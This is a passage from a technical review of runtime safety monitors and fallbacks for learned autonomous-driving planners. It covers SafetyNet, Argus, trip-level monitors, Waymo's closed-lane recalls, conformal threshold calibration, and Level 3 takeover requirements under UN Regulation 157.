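In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet combined a learned planner with a rule-based checker and tested them on the road in downtown San Francisco. The planner took in a list of detected road users, obstacles, traffic lights and map elements instead of raw camera images, so it was not a full end-to-end system. It learned by behaviour cloning from 300 hours of recorded driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco.

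The rules cover all three kinds of test. They reject a trajectory that demands too much acceleration or too sharp a change in steering, runs a red light or a stop sign, violates another driver's right of way, or leaves the drivable surface. They also reject one that overlaps with the predicted position of another road user or leaves too little distance or time to avoid one. After a rejection, the software generates simple alternatives that follow the lane while keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It puts them through the same tests and picks the one closest to the planner's original:

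$$\tau=\arg\min_{\tau^i}\;\lVert\bar\tau-\tau^i\rVert_2$$

Here τ̄ is the rejected trajectory and the τ^i are the alternatives. Vitelli and colleagues give no rule for when every alternative fails.

The paper's best-known result is a 95% cut in collisions in simulation. The simulated drives were based on 80 hours of recordings that the planner had not trained on. The planner alone had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles, and the planner combined with the separate system had 4.6. These counts include passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road edge. Close calls fell by 40%, but episodes in which the car dropped well behind the human driver's pace rose by 29.5%, to 277 per 1,000 miles.

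The planner collided every 11 miles, so there were many errors for simple rules to catch. Many were basic, such as cutting corners and treating large vehicles as if they were of ordinary size. The list of road users included each vehicle's dimensions, so the rules could catch the size mistake by checking for overlap. A better planner would make fewer errors of this kind, so the same rules might prevent a smaller share of its collisions.

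On public roads, the system drove a little over 150 miles with human safety drivers, and the rule-based layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, fewer than one collision would be expected over that distance, so the road test was too short to confirm the rate.

One of the simulated failures shows a weakness in testing plans one at a time. The checker had accepted a plan that took the car close to the center line, because no rule limited how close it could drive. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the checker's fallback trajectory could no longer leave a comfortable gap.

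### Argus and planners that work from camera images

A planner that works directly from images may not provide a list of road users that a checker can use. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the checker in *ARGUS* its own perception network, BEVFormer, which combines the camera images into a view from above. They tested the checker on UniAD, VAD and a third research planner, TCP.

Argus predicts the movement of the car and everything around it for three seconds. It represents them as rectangles, which it enlarges further into the forecast to allow for errors. It checks for an approaching collision, a missed stop signal or a stalled car. In the chosen setting, four warnings of a collision or missed signal in the last five checks trigger a takeover, and the planner regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

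The stalling test is meant to distinguish a stuck car from a waiting one. Argus treats the car as stalled if it has stood almost still for a set number of checks outside any area governed by a stop sign or red light. A car in a long traffic queue therefore also counts as stalled. The replacement driver would probably do little harm there, since it adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front.

After a takeover, the replacement driver searches a grid for a path round stationary obstacles and sets its speed with a standard car-following formula. In one simulated run, UniAD stopped indefinitely behind a parked vehicle. Argus took over, steered round the vehicle and then returned control, which a checker that could only brake could not have done.

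All the experiments took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The results for UniAD on 220 short routes are typical. One version of Argus used the cameras, and the other received exact data on the surroundings from the simulator.

| UniAD on the short routes | Alone | Argus with cameras | Argus with exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 44.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Collisions per km | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
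| Missed stop signals per km | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stalls per km | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Overtaking routes completed without a violation (%) | 13.3 | 22.2 | 51.1 |

Wang and colleagues report that Argus raised the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, by 150% on average. That figure averages a 54% gain on the short routes and a 247% gain on 20 long ones. The 54% is more informative, because a large percentage gain on the long routes can still leave a very low score. UniAD's score on them rose from 0.5 to 2.1 out of 100, and no planner completed any of them without a violation, with or without Argus.

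With cameras, Argus made 94% of the takeovers that the researchers defined as necessary, but about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Its benefit is not specific to learned planners, since it also raised the score of Apollo, an open-source modular stack, from 37.2 to 60.6 on the short routes.

The car-following formula would need a lower braking setting on a real road. It assumes comfortable braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can manage in an emergency. When both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the formula gives a desired gap of 9 metres, compared with 40 in the example above. The checks would also need to run faster. Each check with cameras took about 365 milliseconds on the researchers' computers, so the four warnings needed for a takeover would use up more than one of the three seconds that Argus looks ahead.

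### Plans that are safe for the car and wrong for the trip

Argus and SafetyNet both check a plan a few seconds ahead, but a plan can be free of collisions for that long and still take the car somewhere it shouldn't go. Tsai and Hariri added a test for this. They describe a trip by its goal, the checkpoints the car must pass, the regions it must not enter and a limited budget for the journey. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if, in every predicted state, the car is safe and can still complete the trip. Otherwise the car follows its lane and slows down.

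Tests of the monitor used highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, with commands deliberately corrupted so that the car would skip a checkpoint, approach a forbidden region or waste its budget. In 108 runs per method, the faulty planner completed 44% of trips alone and 73% with the new monitor. A Simplex-style safety system that monitored only the vehicle also completed 44% and detected none of the faults in the trip. Most of these runs used a hand-written planner. In a pilot of 36 runs with a learned policy, adding the monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

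The researchers also examined 30 runs that failed despite the monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30. In nine of them, the fault was detected late or not at all, so the fallback was not the only cause of failure. In the other 21, the monitor gave a warning and the simple, cautious fallback driver took over, but the run still failed, often because traffic was dense. This small simulation supports the view that the fallback can be harder to build than the detector, at least when the fallback can do little more than stay in lane and slow down.

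### The empty closed lane

A closed freeway lane is a forbidden region of this kind, but on a real road the monitor isn't given its exact boundaries. Suppose that workers have closed a lane with cones and the next 200 metres are empty. A path straight down the lane is easy to drive and doesn't overlap with anyone's predicted position. The following-distance formula doesn't apply because there is no car in front. If the map still lists the lane as open, the path also passes the legality test, even though people may be working around the next bend. The monitor then approves the planner's error without raising an alarm.

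Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven into closed lanes, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone that had been planned in advance. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way.

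A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month recalled that there were signs, lights and police in the distance "and it sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

The filing attributes the May entries to the software wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These causes call for different remedies. If no part of the software identified the closure, a rule against entering closed lanes would not have been triggered. If the software identified the closure but gave more weight to another hazard, a strict rule could have blocked the path, but the car would then have needed another path that avoided both dangers. Because the filing uses "and/or",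 it is unclear how many of the seven cars each cause explains.

The filing also leaves open whether these failures were silent in the strict sense. Its line for any warning that can occur is blank, which neither proves nor rules out an alarm inside the cars. It does not mention the validation layer that Waymo says it uses to check every trajectory, so an outsider cannot tell whether that layer approved the paths. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on the flooded-road recall of the same spring, describes cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, so in that case detection alone was not enough.

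In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles by updating the software on its own fleet. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

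Waymo cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes, with 11 doing so after 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three entered on 9 November, three days after the company changed its operating area to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, based its response on incidents on two other dates. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

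On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo filed a recall for closed lanes on 19 November, with a remedy still in development and no collisions or injuries reported. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

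The new entries prove that the June remedy was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the failure rate. Waymo's fleet had grown since the spring and its freeway service had reached Austin, so the cars may have passed many more closures. Nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, so the failure rates before and after the remedy can't be compared.

### How independent the checker is

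A checker adds most when its errors have different causes from the planner's. Let p be the share of scenes in which the planner proposes a dangerous path. Let c be the share of those cases in which the same cause also defeats the checker, and q the share of the remaining cases that the checker misses for reasons of its own. The share of scenes in which a dangerous path gets through is then

$$p\,\bigl[c+(1-c)\,q\bigr]$$

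Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 scenes and the checker misses one in 100 of those. If they share no causes of error, a dangerous path gets through once in a million scenes. If a fifth of the dangerous paths result from an object that neither of them detects, one gets through about once in 48,000 scenes. A checker that caught every other dangerous path would improve that only to once in 50,000. A fifth is near the top of the range that Xiong and colleagues found for the share of collisions involving undetected objects.

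SafetyNet's rules evaluate the scene independently of the planner, but they use the same detected objects, map and estimate of the car's position. This kind of checker is therefore almost useless against perception errors, though it can help against bad planning. The simulated drives started from recorded perception output, so they could not show how often an object the perception system missed would have caused a crash.

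Argus has a separate perception network but uses the same kind of camera input as the planner, so glare or dirt on a lens could affect both. When the planner is UniAD, the two networks also have some design in common, because UniAD's image processing is based on BEVFormer. Argus has a formal safety guarantee, but the proof assumes accurate perception, which is the part most likely to fail together with the planner.

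The version with exact data eliminated missed stop signals and more than doubled UniAD's success at overtaking, but it still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.9 for the camera version. Most of the remaining collisions therefore need an explanation other than poor perception, such as wrong forecasts of how others will move, late takeovers or poor driving by the replacement.

Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different sensors, such as radar or lidar when the planner uses cameras. Some companies install a second stack that can drive the car. Different sensors help to detect an object that one of them misses, but they help less with the closed lane. A car that steers between two cones may well have detected both as obstacles but failed to infer that the row of cones closed the lane. Measuring the cones' positions more accurately with lidar doesn't correct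 that error.

A different source of information may help more. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so the checker could have used a current list of closures to identify what the car's own software failed to recognise. Such a list can't include a lane that police closed two minutes ago, and it will sometimes be wrong about when workers placed or removed the cones.

For unplanned closures, the checker has to interpret the scene itself. The rule "do not enter a closed lane" takes one line of code, but deciding whether a lane is closed may require a learned network whose training data has gaps much like the planner's. A cruder rule, such as treating every lane next to a cone as closed, would be easier to verify, but it would also stop the car wherever workers had used cones to guide traffic through.

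Police directions create the same difficulty, because they can require a driver to ignore the usual rules. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November after a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A checker that enforced every red light would reject the right path when an officer waved the car through. To allow it, the checker must recognise the officer and the gesture, and keep both in memory when a passing lorry hides them.

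## Setting the threshold at which the car stops trusting its planner

Many of the warning signs described so far are numbers, such as a collision probability, and engineers have to choose the value at which the car stops following its planner. A lower threshold catches more bad plans but also makes the car abandon more good ones. A better monitor makes fewer errors of both kinds, but engineers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each failure caught.

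### Many checks and few failures

Suppose a planner makes one dangerous error per 10,000 km and the car averages 40 km/h. The car then drives for 250 hours between errors, and a monitor that checks the planner ten times a second makes 9 million checks in that time. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the monitor raises about 90 false alarms for each dangerous error, so at most about one alarm in 91 is real.

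That count treats false alarms as independent, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a mural that triggers the monitor once will probably keep triggering it while it stays in view. If each incident lasts three seconds, or 30 checks, the expected 90 false alarms come from only three incidents. Engineers therefore can't judge a per-check rate until they know how the alarms cluster.

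Xiong and colleagues dealt with this by counting each run of consecutive alarms as one event. They called the event false if no dangerous plan occurred during it or in the three seconds after it. Their test was still far from normal driving, because the research planners began a new episode of dangerous plans every 26 to 45 seconds, at least 20,000 times as often as the planner in the example.

Common test scores such as AUROC don't reflect this difference. AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks plans, so it doesn't depend on how common dangerous plans are. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC for UniAD was almost as high in simulated emergencies (87%) as on recorded drives (90%). But when the monitor was set to find half of the dangerous plans, 95% of its alarms were correct in the simulator, compared with 63% on the recorded drives. This is mainly because half of the simulated plans were dangerous,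 but only 8% of the recorded ones were. On the recorded drives, that setting triggers an alarm for about 2.6% of harmless plans. If that rate also held for the planner in the example, it would cause more than 200,000 false checks for each real failure.

A monitor can also score well in tests by detecting something trivial, such as whether the car is turning, and still be useless on the road. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors for VAD and, under one definition, counted a failure when the planned heading differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. These differences were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn left, predicted failures with an AUROC of almost 80%.

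### Waiting for the alarm to persist

Engineers can remove many false alarms by having the car act only after several alarms in a row. This works well against a momentary flicker in the score but not against the mural, which triggers the alarm on 30 consecutive checks. Waiting also uses up lead time. If the rule requires five alarms at ten checks a second, the fifth may come half a second after the danger appears, and a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. The car therefore needs a longer following distance. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h, lengthening the rear car's response time from half a second to one second increases the smallest safe gap from 40 to about 57 metres.

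Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured this trade-off on robots that push, stack and fold objects. Their monitor uses one score for how unusual the robot's recent observations are and another for how widely its possible next actions vary. It adds up each score over a short window. When they used only the latest time step, it flagged most of the successful runs. They also compared raising the alarm when both scores exceed their thresholds with raising it when either does.

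| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either score, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Both scores, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, strict thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |

The rule that flagged almost every run also raised the earliest alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve a low detection time by flagging too many runs, without being useful. Researchers therefore need to report false alarms, misses and warning time together.

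Few studies of driving do so, and their results are modest. *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) tested a monitor that can block a manoeuvre when the plan conflicts with a language model's reading of other vehicles' intentions. In a replay of a car drifting off the road, the monitor triggered 161 milliseconds before the car would have left its safe corridor. The first version raised nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes because it scored an uncertain reading as half a conflict. Ignoring uncertain readings cut false alarms to about one every three minutes. That is still too many for a taxi, and the detection tests covered only five recorded failures.

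*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency-braking monitor that rarely brakes without cause but misses many collisions. In simulated crossings, it braked in 1.12% of the harmless trials and missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions. When it did brake, it braked an average of 0.35 seconds before the impact. The designers accept the misses because the monitor is a last resort, and they expect the main driving system to handle a crossing that stays visible for several scans.

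A monitor can gain lead time by predicting further ahead, but its forecasts become less certain. Tsai and Hariri varied how many steps ahead their trip monitor predicted. With one or two steps, it reacted too late. On trips without faults, its false rejection rate rose from 1% with one step to 8% with four and 11% with six, then fell to 2% with eight. That drop may be due to chance, because all the success rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trips per setting.

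Current data may not allow early warning of human takeovers. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of ordinary drivers using Level 2 assistance and tested whether models could predict when a driver would take back control, measuring false alarms per hour and warning time. Without the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and with each recording ending before the takeover, every model did little better than chance. Planner failures may be easier to predict, because drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to a planner's mistakes.

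### Calibrating on successes or on failures

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing a threshold from a sample of past cases. It limits one error rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Engineers take n successful drives and record the highest score in each. They sort these values from lowest to highest and call the k-th one M₍ₖ₎. For a chosen error rate α, the threshold is

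$$\tau=M_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the next successful drive resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the n + 1 drives. The chance that its score ever exceeds τ is therefore at most α. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs and an α of 5%, so k is 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the highest of the 19 values. With fewer than 19 runs, k would be larger than n and no finite threshold could guarantee the 5% limit.

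Because the formula uses one score per drive, clustered frames don't affect it. But a 5% false-alarm rate still means a false alarm on up to one trip in 20. If trips average 10 km, the planner in the example makes 1,000 trips between failures, and up to 50 of them would include a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to one trip in 1,000 requires at least 999 successful trips for calibration.

For robot arms, *SAFE* (2025) and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use a threshold that changes as the task progresses, because a score that is normal at the end of a task may be abnormal at the start. This approach is better suited to a robot that repeats one task than to a car, whose trips have no standard sequence.

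Calibrating the threshold on successful drives limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a monitor that outputs random numbers would meet this limit if its threshold were calibrated this way. Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers how well the monitor recognises successes, not failures.

To limit misses, engineers calibrate on failures instead. They take m failures, record the highest score in each while there was still time to act, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share ε of failures, they set

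$$\tau=S_{(j)},\qquad j=\lfloor \varepsilon(m+1)\rfloor$$

and trigger the alarm at or above τ. The brackets now mean rounding down. This version places no limit on false alarms. If m is so small that j is zero, the monitor can only guarantee ε by raising an alarm all the time.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the idea to a driver-warning system, using recorded drives and counting a situation as unsafe when another road user came too close. They found that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for a 5% limit on misses, and reported false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their set-ups. At ten checks a second, a 1% rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Collecting real failures is also slow. If one occurs every 10,000 km, collecting 30 takes 300,000 km of driving, and developers may replace the planner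 in the meantime. Simulation produces failures faster, but the guarantee then covers only failures like the simulated ones.

### Why the guarantee weakens in unfamiliar scenes

Both formulas assume exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases are equally likely to have occurred in any order. A scene unlike anything in the calibration set breaks this assumption, and such scenes are where a learned planner most needs a monitor. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, worn hardware and drifting sensors among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only approximately for tasks outside the calibration set.

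On average, the strict thresholds used by Römer and colleagues should have flagged at most 5.5% of successful runs, but the monitor flagged 16%. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the test scenes, but this may not explain the whole difference, because they had also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, and the theory requires separate ones.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which is not about driving, proves a general limit on how much the error rate can rise when conditions change. The error rate is at most α + ρ, where ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A limit of 1% becomes 21% if ρ is 0.2. In a truly new scene, ρ may be close to one, and the limit then guarantees nothing. *Distributionally Robust Predictive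 Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) builds a margin for such changes into the calibration, but engineers must state in advance how large a change they expect.

An adaptive method needs no such estimate. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict how close a car will come to violating a safety rule and give a range for the prediction. After each step, the software updates its working error rate:

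$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

Here δ is the target error rate, γ is the size of each adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δ_t, which widens the next range. In two race-car case studies, the method met its target error rate where other methods failed.

However, the guarantee applies only to the long-run average. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.05, the gap between the average error and the target is at most 20/T after T steps. At ten steps a second, this limit takes 40 seconds to fall to five percentage points, and a car may have crashed by then. The method also requires data on what actually happened. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's position and every obstacle. This assumption excludes many of the failures that matter most for a learned planner.

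Even if conditions don't change, the limits apply only to the average over all drives. An overall false-alarm rate of 1% might mean almost no false alarms on dry days and one on every fifth trip in snow. Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet.

### When it is worth acting on an alarm

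An error rate alone can't determine the threshold, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. Let p be the probability, given the alarm, that following the planner leads to a crash, and H the harm of that crash. Let r be the share of this harm that the fallback would prevent, and C the fallback's own cost, including delay and any new danger it creates. Using the fallback reduces the expected harm if

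$$p\,r\,H>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{rH}$$

The figures below are invented and give costs as fractions of the harm from one crash.

| Response | Own cost, C/H | Share of harm prevented, r | Worth using if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.0001 | 30% | 0.03% |
| Stop in a safer place | 0.002 | 80% | 0.25% |
| Stop in a fast lane | 0.01 | 80% | 1.25% |

In the opening example, one alarm in 91 is real, so p is 1.1%. Stopping in a fast lane after every alarm would do slightly more harm than good. For each real failure, the car would make 91 stops, which would cause 0.91 crashes and prevent 0.8. If it could stop in a safer place, the 91 stops would cause 0.18 crashes and still prevent 0.8. The same monitor is therefore useful only with the safer fallback. A dangerous fallback also forces engineers to raise the threshold, so the car misses more failures.

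Researchers often choose thresholds by a rule that ignores how much harm each kind of error does. In their braking experiment, Xiong and colleagues maximised Youden's J, the share of dangerous plans caught minus the share of harmless ones flagged. In a simulator where half the plans are dangerous, this minimises expected harm only if an unnecessary stop does as much harm as a necessary one prevents. On a road where one check in 9 million involves a dangerous plan, it would do so only if an unnecessary stop did about a nine-millionth of the harm that a necessary one prevents.

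The rule also needs a realistic value of p. RiskMonitor's training data contains a higher proportion of dangerous plans than the original recordings, so engineers can't use the monitor's output directly as the probability of a crash.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar cost rule to simulated robot arms. They saved the robot's state at many points in each run, then restarted from those points to compare a scripted recovery with letting the run continue. They separately calculated the cost of stopping and starting again. Even if a detector recognised every failing run at the start, unnecessary restarts would outweigh the time saved once it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The real monitors passed on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. Measured by cost, acting on their alarms did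 not beat never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons.

Which failures the robot could still avoid also depended on the available response. With one robot policy, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which carrying on still had at least an even chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery raised this to 34, although under other conditions the recovery made things worse. The percentages don't apply to cars, because every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time. A car crash does far more harm than a restart, so more false alarms are acceptable in a car for each failure prevented.

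### Graded responses and resuming normal driving

A car with several possible responses can choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Using the invented figures above, suppose the car can continue normally, slow down, or stop in a fast lane. It should continue while p is below 0.03%, slow down between 0.03% and about 2%, and stop above that. If stopping were its only alternative to continuing, it should stop above 1.25%, so adding a milder response raises the threshold for stopping.

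Slowing down also gives the car more room to make its next decision. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, and the car travels half as far while it waits to see whether an alarm persists. Widening the gap to the vehicle in front gives it more time. Both responses do little harm if the alarm is false, so the car can start them on weak evidence.

If doubt remains, the car can ask a human. The threshold for asking depends partly on how many questions people can answer. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets it as a quantile of the scores from the robot's own operation, so that α becomes the intended share of situations that lead to a question. When the researchers recalibrated this threshold as the robot learned, the number of questions largely stopped falling as the robot improved. A fixed quantile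 selects the most doubtful few per cent of situations, even when the planner could handle them.

The last response is to stop, which a car may be able to do in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes AESOP, a system by Sinha and colleagues that detects unusual situations and then uses a large language model to choose a fallback. Choosing takes time, so the car needs a default response in case the model's output comes too late.

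Returning control to the planner requires a separate, stricter threshold. If the car left automated driving at a score of 0.6 and resumed it below 0.6, a score hovering around that value would switch control back and forth. Engineers can instead require the score to stay below 0.3 for ten seconds before the planner resumes. Argus applies the same idea to counts, taking over after four warnings but returning control only after 20 clear checks.

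Once the car has slowed down or stopped, a collision monitor may give a risk score near zero even though the scene that the planner could not handle is still there. If the car resumed because of that low score, it could drive into the same situation again. It is safer to let the planner keep producing plans for driving at normal speed, without the car following them, and to return control only when those plans pass the monitor's check.

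## Handing control to the person in the driver's seat

When a Level 3 system issues a takeover request, the driver may be reading e-mail and mainly needs time to get ready to drive. Drivers using Level 2 systems often get no request, so they first have to notice that something is wrong.

### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the driver watches a film on the built-in display, and the system issues a takeover request. The times below are invented, and real ones vary widely from person to person.

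| Stage | Seconds after the alert starts | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The driver looks at the road | 1 | 36 |
| The driver's hands touch the wheel | 2.5 | 90 |
| The driver understands the scene | 6 | 217 |
| The driver has stable control | 9 | 325 |

A sound or vibration is better than a dashboard light at alerting a driver who is looking elsewhere. The driver then looks up and puts down whatever they are holding. They can touch the wheel quickly because it is always in the same place and they don't need to understand the traffic first.

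Deciding what to do takes longer. The driver has to find out how fast the car is going, whether another vehicle is alongside and why the system asked for help. A glance can show where a vehicle is, but the driver has to watch it to judge its speed. The reason for the request can be especially hard to find with a learned planner. If the alarm came from disagreement within an ensemble, for example, the monitor has a score but no explanation to display, and the driver may search for an obstacle when the problem is a confusing lane marking. Finally, the driver has to steer and brake by the right amount after a long period without feeling how the car responds.

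*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a driving-simulator study, found that drivers with better awareness of the situation responded faster, particularly in their reflexive responses. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, roughly the mental effort a driver has left over for driving, so a driver can take over promptly and still drive badly.

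### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which carmakers have sold as Level 3. It applies on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

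The system must issue a takeover request in these situations among others:

- A planned event is approaching, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway.
- The system detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
- A failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.
- The driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt or no longer seems able to respond.
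- The driver presses the accelerator or brake, or switches on the indicator.

The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. The car must switch off any film or game on its own displays at the same time, but it cannot stop the person from using a phone or reading a book. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration.

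If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. Until then it must keep driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because the road is blocked.

After a severe failure of the vehicle or the automation, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. An imminent collision calls for a separate emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. The regulation defines a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. Once the danger has passed, the system continues to operate.

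During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder very briefly to jolt the driver into paying attention, or after a severe failure. The manoeuvre ends when the car stops or the driver takes over.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements up to the end of 2025. Going by their summaries, none changes the ten-second rule or the braking limit. GlobalAutoRegs says UN members were due to vote in June 2026 on a fifth supplement, which would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

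### What the car checks about the driver

A sleeping driver cannot respond to a takeover request, so the regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

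If a driver loses consciousness just after the last confirmation, a car that uses all the time these limits allow warns after 30 seconds, issues the request after 45 and cannot start its manoeuvre until 55. At 130 km/h, it travels about 2 km in that time. Manufacturers may set shorter times. The delay does little harm while the system is driving well, but it matters if the planner gets into difficulty during the same minute.

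The car also has to determine when the driver has taken over. Taking hold of the wheel in response to the request is enough only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. No sensor can confirm that the driver has understood the scene, so the car may return control between the second and third stages in the table above.

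### Ten seconds in metres

A car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 35 metres to stop, or about 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres before the manoeuvre may begin and 163 metres while braking, a total of 524 metres.

For a planned event such as an exit, the regulation requires the system to request a handover early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At a constant 130 km/h, the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit.

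For an unplanned event, the system only has to issue the request when it detects the event. If a row of cones closing the lane becomes recognisable 200 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches it in five and a half seconds, so the driver doesn't get ten seconds. The regulation does require the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane, and braking at 3.3 metres per second squared from the moment of detection would be enough. But the software must first recognise that the lane is closed, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do.

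The ten-second rule is therefore demanding for a learned planner. After issuing a takeover request, the system must keep driving for up to ten seconds through the scene that triggered the request. The exception for severe failures may not apply, because the regulation describes these as very improbable faults and gives the failure of an electronic control unit as an example. A planner that misreads a construction zone while every part is working doesn't clearly fit that description. Unless the manufacturer has installed other software that can drive during the wait, a safe handover depends on the planner's errors developing slowly enough for the driver to take over before they become dangerous.

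### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It compares mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher, both within and between studies. Comparing conditions within a study is fairer because the participants use the same equipment and face similar traffic.

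The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports mean takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when using a handheld device or doing a task that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

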